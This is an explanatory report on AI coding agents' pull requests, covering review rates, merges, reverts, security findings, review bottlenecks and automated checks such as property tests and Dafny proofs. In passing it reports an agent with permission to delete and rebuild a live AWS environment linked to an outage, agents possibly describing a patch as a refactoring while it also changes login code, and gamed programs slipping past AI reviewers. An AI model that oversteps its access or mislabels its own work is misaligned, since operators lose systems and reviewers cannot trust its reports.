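In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganize code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The corresponding rates for people's changes were between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects save their attention for riskier changes, but an agent's misunderstanding in an unread test can also do lasting harm.

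### Merges that a bot carried out

A project can also let software merge a change, for instance as soon as its tests pass. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that bot accounts had merged only 54 pull requests from agents, or 0.24% of the agents' merged pull requests. A person had finished reviewing 33 of the 54 before the merge, and the other 21 had no recorded review.

Even in those 21 cases, an agent may not have decided to merge. A person may have set the rule that triggered the merge, and GitHub's timeline doesn't show the project's merge settings. The count would also leave out any merge an agent made through a developer's account. Fully automatic merging therefore looks rare in public projects, but these records aren't enough to tell how rare.

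### How often projects accept agents' work

Acceptance rates vary a lot between agents and also depend on which pull requests the researchers include. The first column below uses Kraishan's counts from repositories with more than 100 stars. The second uses counts from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), which covers repositories with at least 500 stars and excludes pull requests that were still open or that only bots had reviewed.

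| Author | Merged, broader sample | Merged, narrower sample |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% |
| People | 76.4% | – |

Copilot gains nearly 16 points from the change of sample and Codex loses nearly 12, although the agents are the same.

Who opens the pull request matters even more. In Yoshioka and colleagues' statistical model, when the same account opened and closed a pull request, the odds of a merge were 219 times higher for people's requests and 5,419 times higher for agents' than when different accounts did. A developer who can merge code and opens a pull request for an agent has often already decided to use the patch. If the patch is bad, the developer can discard it without opening a pull request, so the failure never enters the statistics. When an agent opens pull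 requests by itself, no developer discards the bad patches first.

Agents and people also send their work to different projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares people's pull requests with those from agents whose involvement was not disclosed. Projects merged 87.4% of the agents' pull requests and 78.9% of the people's. Within the same repository, however, the agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. Both can be true if agents send more of their work to projects that merge a larger share of pull requests.

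| Project | Agents' requests merged | People's requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 819 of 900 (91%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Strict | 56 of 100 (56%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Both | 875 of 1,000 (87.5%) | 775 of 1,000 (77.5%) |

Agents do worse than humans in each project but better overall, because they send most of their work to the lenient project. Comparing within projects removes this effect, but agents may still get different tasks from humans. A study by Watanabe and colleagues, which Farrag summarizes, compared Claude Code's pull requests with human-written ones from the same authors and projects, and found that Claude Code's were merged less often.

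Acceptance also varies with the type of reviewer. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) covers 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 68.37% of those reviewed only by people and 45.20% of those reviewed only by AI. This doesn't show that AI reviews lower the chance of a merge, because an AI reviewer may be the only one to comment on a change that doesn't interest the maintainers.

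The figures above all come from public repositories. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software development, has published figures from 253 organizations and 2.7 million pull requests. ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports that the best-performing organizations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days and 92% of people's, while the weaker ones merged only 37% of agents'. The data is LinearB's own, and the company used the results to promote a new product for agents.

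### Why projects reject them

Agents' pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than technical failure. Peralta's team read 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found clear signs of a technical failure, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or being inactive for too long. The remaining 33.1% had no usable explanation.

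Technical failures made up 47.8% of Codex's rejections but 24.2% of Devin's, so Devin's code was faulty less often than its low acceptance rate suggests.

Some merged pull requests needed more work after the agent submitted them. In 56 of 364 merged pull requests (15.4%), a reviewer had either requested changes that the agent then made or added commits to the patch. These changes mostly added missing tests, fixed settings for automatic checks or brought the code into line with the project's conventions. Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of the 56. Peralta and colleagues saw no such exchange in 79.1% of the merged cases, although they describe the whole sample as human-reviewed.

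### Reverts and rewrites

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which being merged was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. Researchers therefore track what happens to the code after it is merged. The plainest sign of trouble is a revert, in which somebody undoes a change. Kraishan checked pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for reverts within 90 days of the merge.

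| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | – | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and the measure is rough. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and looked for later commits to it whose messages read like a revert's. Such a commit may have undone someone else's edit to the same file, and the method misses code that a developer rewrote without calling it a revert. Developers also chose which agent got each task, so Codex may have had safer work.

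Other researchers track individual lines of code until somebody changes or deletes them. They usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups of lines change at any given time. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and 1.5 means that agents' lines change at a 50% higher rate than people's.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no clear difference between agents' lines and people's (ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw counts, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of people's were still unchanged at the end, but agents' lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them.

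Earlier studies disagreed about how well agent-written code survives. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) investigated why by analyzing 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to compare code within or across repositories.

Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot in this sample, tended to last longer than people's code. Analysis choices changed the size of this difference but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's when they treated every line as independent. Only 3 did so after accounting for how lines in one repository often change together, which is no more than chance would produce.

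The adjustment matters because a single commit can rewrite a thousand lines, and counting each line as separate evidence would make one developer's decision look like a strong trend. Kraishan doesn't report a similar adjustment, so Devin's higher revert rate could also depend on a few repositories.

Long-lived code isn't necessarily good either. Developers may leave a line alone because it works or because nobody uses it, and they may change a sound line to add a feature, so researchers need to know why a line changed to judge quality.

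### Bug fixes and repeated code

Xia and Miller found that bug fixes, security fixes and reverts together changed lines written by agents at a 49% higher rate than lines written by people. The confidence interval runs from 5% to 112%, so the difference could be small or very large. Bug fixes alone had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's within 180 days.

They also followed whole projects from month to month. When the share of agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The odds rose by about as much for commits written by people, so the increase did not come only from agents correcting their own code.

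These results depend on correctly telling bug fixes from other changes. Xia and Miller mainly used rules that look for typical words and prefixes in commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. In a check of 100 commits, the labels agreed almost perfectly with a human's. But Rahman and colleagues tried several methods on their own data and found that keyword rules agreed poorly with people, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people did with each other. They also re-ran Xia and Miller's design and found that the result on corrective work changed with the classifier. An earlier study by Sawada and colleagues found the reverse, with later commits fixing bugs mostly in people's files and adding features mostly in agents' files. The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

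People seem to do much of the maintenance on agent-written code. They made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines in Xia and Miller's data, and most of the modifications of any kind in Rahman's. Sawada's team found that people made about 83% of all later commits to files that agents had created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most follow-up fixes came from the same agent, but they counted only pull requests that fixed earlier ones, not every later commit.

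The evidence on duplication is thinner. Farrag cites a study by Huang and colleagues of one Python project, crewAI, in which agents often wrote new code instead of reusing existing functions. Ben's agent made the same mistake when it wrote a second sorting function. Duplicated code can work at first, but somebody has to make every later correction twice.

Slower harm of this kind may show up only across a whole project. Xia and Miller describe a study by He and colleagues of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checkers rose and stayed higher.

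### Security weaknesses

Xia and Miller compared security by running two scanners on the code before and after every commit. One looks for risky patterns in source code, and the other for outside libraries with known vulnerabilities.

| Finding | Agents' rate relative to people's |
|---|---|
| Weakness in source code, any severity | 1.14 times |
| Weakness in source code, high severity | 1.51 times |
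| Vulnerable library, any severity | 1.10 times |
| Vulnerable library, high severity | 1.15 times |

These rates allow for the number of lines changed, and all four differences are statistically significant.

Kraishan's results look more favorable to agents. He searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of risky code, such as passwords written directly into a program. At least one kind appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Passwords and similar secrets appeared in 0.9% of agents' and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times larger than the other agents', so there was more code to search.

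The two studies differ so much in method and data that their results don't really contradict each other. Kraishan used simple text patterns to check code in three programming languages from before August 2025. Xia and Miller used full scanners on later code and compared rates per line. When Kraishan compared rates per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), which covers agents' pull requests that nobody discussed, including rejected ones, 98.53% did not change the number of known weaknesses. A patch that removes one weakness and adds another would also leave that number unchanged.

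A scanner's finding doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code, and scanners miss flaws that depend on what the program is for. For example, if the club's website let any member open any other member's invoice, a scanner might find no risky pattern in the code. Neither Kraishan nor Xia and Miller first checked whether the code worked correctly, so their figures can't show how often correct agent code is insecure.

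### Failures in production

In March 2026, customers couldn't see product details or complete purchases on Amazon's shopping site and app for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times then reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting about a series of incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed new uses of generative AI, without established safeguards, as a factor contributing to the incidents.

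Amazon told Tom's Hardware that the meeting was a regular weekly one and that reviewing the site's availability was part of normal business, but it didn't confirm that AI had caused the outage. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that only some of the incidents involved AI coding tools, and that it isn't known which ones the meeting discussed. So the reports don't establish that an agent wrote the code that took the site offline.

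The link to an agent is more direct in an earlier case at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. PC Gamer mentions reports that an AI tool had permission to delete and rebuild a system's environment. Amazon called that month's two AWS outages "extremely limited" and has treated such cases as access problems, in which the tool had permissions it should not have had.

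If Amazon is right about that, better code review might not have prevented the outage, because the agent was acting on a running system rather than proposing a patch. Amazon responded to the later incidents by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times report.

Broader figures on production failures come mainly from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs and surveyed leaders at US technology companies. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that most teams in the survey said they often release AI-written code without checking it line by line. A large majority of the organizations had at least one production failure linked to AI code in the previous six months, and about three in ten had found new security vulnerabilities.

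The survey also reported critical problems in running software at nearly twice the rate for AI-written code as for "peer-reviewed human-authored code". Colleagues had reviewed the human code, so if nobody read the AI-written code closely, the difference could come from the missing review rather than from who wrote the code. New Relic also has an obvious interest in concluding that companies should monitor AI-written code more closely.

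### Does skipping review cause the problems?

None of these studies isolates the effect of skipping review. Xia and Miller come closest. For each of 177 projects, they calculated how fast lines written by agents changed relative to lines written by people. Of the six project characteristics they tested, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant association with this ratio. The ratio was about 6% higher on average for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review.

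The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that corresponds to an increase of 0.1% to 12%. The six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and Xia and Miller chose them after exploring the same data, which makes a significant result more likely by chance. The ratio counts every change to a line, including those that add features, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more bugs.

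They see a broader pattern in which weaker safeguards go with more maintenance, and say that weak testing pointed the same way. Their table suggests the opposite for testing, since projects in which tests made up more of the changed files had a higher ratio, though this result was not significant.

Projects that skip review are likely to differ in other ways. They may be understaffed, in a hurry or still experimenting, and any of these could lead to more rewriting even if somebody had read every patch. Farrag cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues that linked low review coverage to more defects after release, but that study predates coding agents and also shows only an association.

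Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes within one project has the opposite weakness. If maintainers mainly review the risky changes, those may well cause more trouble later, making review look harmful. There is a hint of this in Yoshioka's data, where each additional reviewer comment on an agent's pull request was associated with 2.8% lower odds of a merge, probably because people comment more on patches that need more work.

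A team could avoid both problems with an experiment. It would take agents' pull requests that had passed the same automatic checks, randomly choose which ones a second person must read, and count the reverts, bug fixes and failures in each group over the following months. For safety, it could leave out changes to payments, passwords and similar code, but the result would then not apply to the changes where a missed mistake would do the most harm.

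## What can human reviewers still check as the volume grows?

Adding agents does not give a team more hours for human review. Suppose a team has ten hours a week for review and produces 40 changes a week, so each change can get 15 minutes. If agents raise the number to 120, each can get only five minutes. To keep giving every change 15 minutes, the team would need 30 hours a week. If it still has only ten, it can give 40 changes 15 minutes each and leave the other 80 unread.

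### Slower reviews at 718 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied how 718 companies changed after adopting coding agents. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing engineering work, and covered about 300 million commits, pull requests and other events from January 2021 to March 2026. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes the paper, they compared companies that adopted agents at different times. For example, if pull requests rose by 40% at a company that had just adopted agents, and by 15% over the same months at companies that hadn't, the estimated effect would be 25 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without agents.

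| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average size of a pull request | No significant change |
| Average time from submission to merge | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | From 13% to about 25% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and features | No significant change |

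Some press reports confuse these figures. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives 49% as the increase in comments, but the article below it reports increases of 49% in review time and 35% in comments. The article's version is right, because the average review time it reports rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, which is 49%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* explains that this is the whole time between submitting a change and merging it. Much of it may be waiting, so the figure doesn't show that reviewers read for 49% longer.

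Somebody has to read returned pull requests again. Before adoption, 13 of every 100 pull requests came back, so if each needed exactly one more reading, reviewers had 113 readings to do. After adoption, there are 123 pull requests for every 100 before, and a quarter come back, so the same assumption gives about 154 readings, or 36% more. The share of employees who review grew by only 14%.

The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed work, but a smaller increase is possible. Chen and Stratton counted only work that companies had recorded as finished in Jira, a program for tracking tasks.

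It is unclear why reviewers sent back so many more changes. Since pull requests did not get larger, agents' code may have needed more correction. But a junior engineer told the researchers that after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve it. Only one person on the project could do so, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. Rules like these would lead to longer waits and more requests for changes even if the code was as good as before.

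Jellyfish offered other explanations for the flat output in a post about an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies. Developers may have spent the time they saved on testing, or companies may have kept AI away from their most important features. Jellyfish also reported that pull requests were moving faster and that quality did not seem to suffer, so the slowdown may be specific to agents, as opposed to earlier, simpler coding assistants.

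Nearly 80% of the companies had also tried AI reviewers by March 2026, though these took part in only 10.8% of pull requests.

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that ordered its developers to merge twice as many pull requests, a target it reached after ten months. According to Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, the study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and no journal or conference had yet accepted it.

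Review did not hold this company back, but each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. This shift while the workload doubled suggests that people were reading less closely, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar result by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. In Agarwal and colleagues' own sample of public projects, however, more of the agents' changes got some human review as the months passed.

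The rates of reverts and of fixes after merging stayed flat, but at a flat rate the number of known failures grows with the number of merged changes. A company that reverts 2% of its merged changes will revert 20 a month if it merges 1,000, and 40 if it merges 2,000.

A flat rate is still good news about the average change, because both rates should have risen if agents' code had been much worse in ways that developers quickly noticed. But both rates also depend on how many faults developers find. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of those. If the faulty share later rises to 5%, and developers who know the code less well find only 40% of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%. Developers also rarely revert a change for duplicating a function or making the next feature harder to build.

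Flat rates also don't show that human review was unnecessary, because the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so those who gained the most may have differed from the rest to begin with.

### More code than releases

Estimates for public projects also show a larger increase in code written than in software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that AI tools raised coding activity on GitHub by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. According to Pipeline Mag, a version of the paper covering more than 500,000 developers estimates that the most autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. For agents that edit code alongside a developer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports increases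 of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases.

The researchers explain this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs are only useful in fixed proportions, like car bodies and sets of wheels. They estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort, which is low. A standard formula shows what this means:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3

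Y is finished output, A is what AI contributes and H is human effort. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling A alone raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited A can't raise it above 1.26. Doubling both A and H doubles Y. A company in this position gains little from more agents unless it also frees up human time.

Human effort here includes everything people do after the code is written, such as testing and deciding what to release, so the estimate isn't specific to review. Finished software may also go unused. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

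### Do changes wait for review or for release?

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing programs, argues that most companies are wrong to see review as their bottleneck. It suggests counting the changes that have passed review but haven't reached users. If approved changes collect in a batch before each release, it says, review cannot be the bottleneck, and faster review would only make the batch larger. It claims this applies to 92% of teams but gives no source for the figure.

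Release becomes the constraint when it can't handle every change that arrives, so changes can wait in a batch even when review is the constraint. Suppose the club updates its website every four weeks and includes every change approved since the last update. If reviewers approve 40 changes a week, each release contains 160, and if they approve 80, it contains 320. Every change waits for the next release, but review determines how many reach the members. Now suppose somebody has to test each release by hand and has time for only 100 changes. At 40 approvals a week, 60 changes are left over the first time, and the backlog keeps growing. A team can tell whether release is the constraint by checking whether the backlog grows from one release to the next.

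Chen and Stratton found a delay before the merge, which slow releases wouldn't directly explain. Their data doesn't show whether more changes also piled up after the merge. At He's company, merges doubled despite the review queue, but a count of merges doesn't measure how much of that code reached users. In Demirer's results, releases rose by only 30%, which could reflect slow reviews or slow releases. Each release may also contain more changes than before.

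O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes data from the testing service CircleCI that suggests changes are being delayed before they are merged. Across 28 million automated runs, total activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch fell by 7%. If approved changes were mainly waiting for release, activity on main should have been higher. Failing tests or undecided product questions, rather than review, could be causing the delay.

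People who work in the field don't give a consistent answer about where the bottleneck is. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, 85% thought AI had moved it to reviewing and validating code. The same report also lists compliance, security scanning and deployment as places where work waits. Octopus Deploy is probably right about some companies, but its argument doesn't account for the longer waits before merging.

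### What a person can judge

Tests can't show whether their expected answers are what the club wanted. If an agent writes code that charges 65-year-olds the full fee and a test that expects that fee, the treasurer could spot the mistake from one sentence in the pull request.

A reviewer can also judge how a change fits the rest of the program. Ben's second sorting function passed its tests, but anyone who knew about `sort_names` would have asked why the club needed another one. Sometimes nobody needs the change. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) gives the example of a flawless refactoring of a feature that the company is about to drop. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells software for merging changes, and uses AI reviewers, but doesn't expect them to catch this.

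Finally, a reviewer can ask who will maintain the code after it is merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that respondents did not reject pull requests just because AI had written them. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, even a correct patch can be hard to review, because the reviewer has to work out the missing explanation.

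Most of these questions depend more on knowing the project than on reading every line. In five minutes, a reviewer can often tell whether a change is wanted and in the right place, but can't reliably trace how 500 new lines behave. Reviewers also learn the codebase by reading changes, so a team that only skims them may gradually lose the knowledge it needs to make these quick judgments.

### Making each change quicker to judge

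Keeping changes small is common advice. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier research linked the size and spread of a change to the reviewer's workload and to how many defects reviewers find. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily had pull requests that were 154% larger and took 91% longer to review. These are correlations, and Chen and Stratton found slower reviews without any growth in size, so small changes alone won't solve the problem. Splitting a patch also helps only if a reviewer can accept or reject each piece separately.

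A team can also review the specification, a written description of what the program should do, before an agent writes any code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* recommends this to reduce both the amount of generated code and its defects. For the club's fee, the team would first agree that "a member aged 65 pays $20", which takes a minute and prevents the wrong function and its wrong test. Muku's planning experiment offers indirect support, but he did not test whether people find mistakes in a specification. Reviewing the specification also doesn't prove that the agent followed it.

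Evidence attached to the patch can save the reviewer from reproducing it. For the fee, this could be the exact test command, its output and a list of the fees at ages 17, 18, 64 and 65. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked for this kind of validation, but the survey didn't test whether it helps them find faults. In the study by Hu and colleagues, most AI reviewers let more gamed programs through after learning that the programs had passed a weak test. People may make the same mistake, so the evidence should show what the tests checked as well as that they passed.

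### Sorting changes by risk

Danjou advises varying the depth of review by the type of change. He would merge routine library updates automatically if they pass their checks, look briefly at refactorings, and read carefully only the changes that alter behavior, affect shared interfaces or are hard to undo. His advice is based on running his own company, not on a controlled comparison.

Three changes to the club's website show how a team might do this.

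When a patch corrects the spelling on a help page, a reviewer needs only to glance at the new text. An automatic check confirms that the patch changes only that page, and somebody can restore the old page in a minute if the new text is wrong. A new command in installation instructions would need more care, because a reader might run it and delete data.

**A refactoring** moves `fee` to another file without changing what it does. A differential test compares the old and new versions at every age from 0 to 120. The reviewer checks that the new location makes sense and that no other agent is working on the old file. The change is easy to undo at first, but becomes harder once other code depends on it.

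Suppose an authentication change keeps members logged in for 30 days. A reviewer who understands the login system reads the whole patch and asks what happens on a shared computer, or after a member changes their password. The team also has to consider whether it can reverse the harm as well as the code. It can restore the old code quickly, but that won't help if a stranger has already read a member's invoices.

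If the week's 120 changes fall into these groups, the team can divide its ten hours like this:

| Kind of change | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and similar | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Refactoring and similar | 48 | 5 | 240 |
| Authentication and similar | 12 | 25 | 300 |

The riskiest changes now get 25 minutes instead of five, without any extra reviewing time. But a risky change misfiled as low-risk gets almost no attention. An agent might describe its patch as a refactoring although it also changes the login code, so the team should sort changes by the files and behavior they affect, not by their titles. The team can also read a few randomly chosen low-risk changes in full each week to see how often the sorting is wrong.

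Changes to tests, which projects in Agarwal's study often merged unread, are easy to misfile too.

The right categories depend on the project. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani contrasts a hobby program that has a dozen users with a ten-year-old business system, and argues that most advice suits only one of them.

### Owners and a limit on agents

An agent can't take responsibility for its patch after the merge, so a named person has to. That person should be able to explain the change, answer the reviewer's questions and fix it later. Practitioners in the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues wanted to know who the responsible person was before they spent time on a review.

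LinearB's figures are consistent with this. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, agents' pull requests wait more than five times as long for review as others, and one problem is that they may not have a clear owner. LinearB did not assign owners at random, so we can't tell from the figures how much a named owner would shorten the wait. The agents' changes may also have been less urgent.

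The simplest way to keep the review queue from growing is to run fewer agents. A team that has 600 minutes a week for review and needs 15 minutes per change can review 40 changes, enough for four agents that each produce ten a week. If a quarter of the changes need a second full reading, the team can review only 32, which is enough for three agents.

Danjou reports that when he runs seven Claude sessions at once, without such a limit, he produces more code but judges it less well because he keeps switching between tasks. Willison had the same worry about reviewing even one agent's work. These are personal accounts, and the right number of agents will differ between people and tasks. The calculation also covers only reviewing time, so a team that often has to answer agents' questions or resolve conflicts should start with fewer.

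### Who pays in volunteer projects

A company can move employees to code review, as Chen and Stratton's companies did, but a volunteer project usually can't, and it doesn't control how many agents strangers run. If ten people each spend five minutes generating a patch that takes 30 minutes to review, they spend 50 minutes in total and create five hours of work for the maintainers.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarize several studies of this problem. Baltes and colleagues examined 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content and found that extra work for reviewers was one of three main themes. In other work, they compare maintainers' attention to a shared pasture, which each user can overuse with little harm to themselves.

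Newcomers are affected too. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than they estimated it would have been otherwise. The rate may have fallen because maintainers became more suspicious of strangers or because the patches were worse. In a study from before coding agents, casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.73% of commits. Losing them would barely reduce the amount of code, but some long-term maintainers start as casual contributors.

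Some projects have responded with rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Another study found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects with such policies, although these projects may also be better organized in other ways. Disclosure rules depend on contributors being honest, and a maintainer still has to open a pull request to see whether the contributor understands it.

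The practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues put more weight on how newcomers took part in the current review than on their profile or reputation. This gives a newcomer who used an agent a fair chance to show that they understand the patch, but maintainers have to spend time on the conversation before they can judge this.

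## What can automated checks establish about agent-written code?

A reviewer with five minutes for a change must leave most line-by-line checking to programs. These checks differ in how many inputs they cover and how much of the required behavior they examine. A type checker covers every input but enforces only a narrow rule, while an ordinary test checks the exact answer for a single input.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it needs | What it misses |
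|---|---|---|---|
| Type check or static analysis | The tool found no violation of its own rules | The source code and a set of rules | Wrong answers of the right type |
| Regression test | The program still gives the known answers | Inputs with known answers | Inputs that nobody chose |
| Property-based test | A general rule held for every generated input | A rule that all correct answers satisfy | Faults that the rule allows, and rare inputs |
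| Differential test | Two programs agreed on every input tried | A second version to compare with | Faults that both versions share |
| AI review | A model found nothing it considered serious | The request, the patch and ideally the surrounding code | Varies with the model and the patch |
| Formal proof | The code meets its specification for every input | An exact specification and a proof | Whatever the specification omits or gets wrong |

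Static analysis examines source code without running it. A type checker, for example, can catch the earlier mix-up between a list and a dictionary, but not the one between dollars and cents. Static analyzers also raise false alarms, since they often can't determine which combinations of conditions can occur when the program runs.

Regression tests are useful for checking agent-written code because their expected results predate the patch, so an agent's misreading of the request can't have influenced them.

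### One function under three checks

Suppose an agent has rewritten the club's sorting function:

```python
def sort_names(names, descending=False):
    result = sorted(set(names), key=str.lower)
    return result[::-1] if descending else result
```

The old test passes because adam, Bea and Zoe still come back in the right order. But `set` removes duplicates, so if two members are called Zoe, one disappears from the list. A type checker also accepts the function, because it still takes and returns a list of names.

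A property-based test states a rule that every correct answer must satisfy, and a library generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. Hypothesis, a Python library, tries 100 inputs by default.

```python
@given(st.lists(st.text()))
def test_sort_names(names):
    result = sort_names(names)
    keys = [name.lower() for name in result]
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(keys, keys[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(names)
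```

The first assertion checks that neighboring names are in order, and the second checks that each name appears as often in the result as in the input. The agent's function breaks the second rule. Hypothesis then looks for the simplest input that triggers the failure, which is a list of two empty names. Whoever writes such a test doesn't have to work out the right answer for any particular list, but does have to think of both rules, because the faulty function would pass with only the first assertion.

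Now suppose the agent removes `set`, and both rules hold. The old function is still on main, so the team can also run a differential test, which gives both versions the same generated lists:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.text()), st.booleans())
def test_same_as_before(names, descending):
    assert new.sort_names(names, descending) == old.sort_names(names, descending)
```

This test can still fail when neither result breaks the club's rules. If the list contains "Adam" followed by "adam" and the caller asks for Z to A, the old function keeps the two in their original order and the new one swaps them. Somebody then has to decide whether the difference matters. The test also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Both sort by letter codes, and "é" has a higher code than "z", so both put Élodie after Zoe.

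A formal specification states the rules in a language that a program can use to check a proof. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A first attempt in Dafny might look like this, where `InOrder` compares two names without regard to case:

```dafny
method SortNames(names: seq<string>) returns (result: seq<string>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> InOrder(result[i], result[j])
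{
  result := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires each name in the result to be in order with every later one. This function ignores its input and returns an empty list, yet the proof succeeds because an empty list has no names in the wrong order. The proof is valid, but the specification doesn't require the result to contain the names from the input, which the club also wants.

Adding `ensures multiset(result) == multiset(names)` fixes this by requiring the same names, each the same number of times. A proof of both lines would cover lists of any length, which no number of tests can do. But if `InOrder` compares letter codes, Élodie would still come after Zoe, and a treasurer reading the printed list would notice at once.

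### How well agents do with properties and proofs

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent examine 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, inferred properties, tested them with Hypothesis and wrote bug reports. When the researchers reviewed reports by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described bugs they would have reported to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that a scoring rubric ranked highest, 86% were valid.

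These packages already had many users and tests, so the method can find faults that ordinary tests miss. But nearly half of the unranked reports were false alarms, which take time to dismiss. A false alarm can occur, for instance, when an agent infers a property that the package was never meant to have. The valid reports also don't show how many bugs the agent missed.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for code with a proof that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean (a language for writing mathematical proofs). The tasks differed between languages, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the language. Most of the programs were short, often a single function, so the results are little evidence of whether models could prove a whole web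 service correct.

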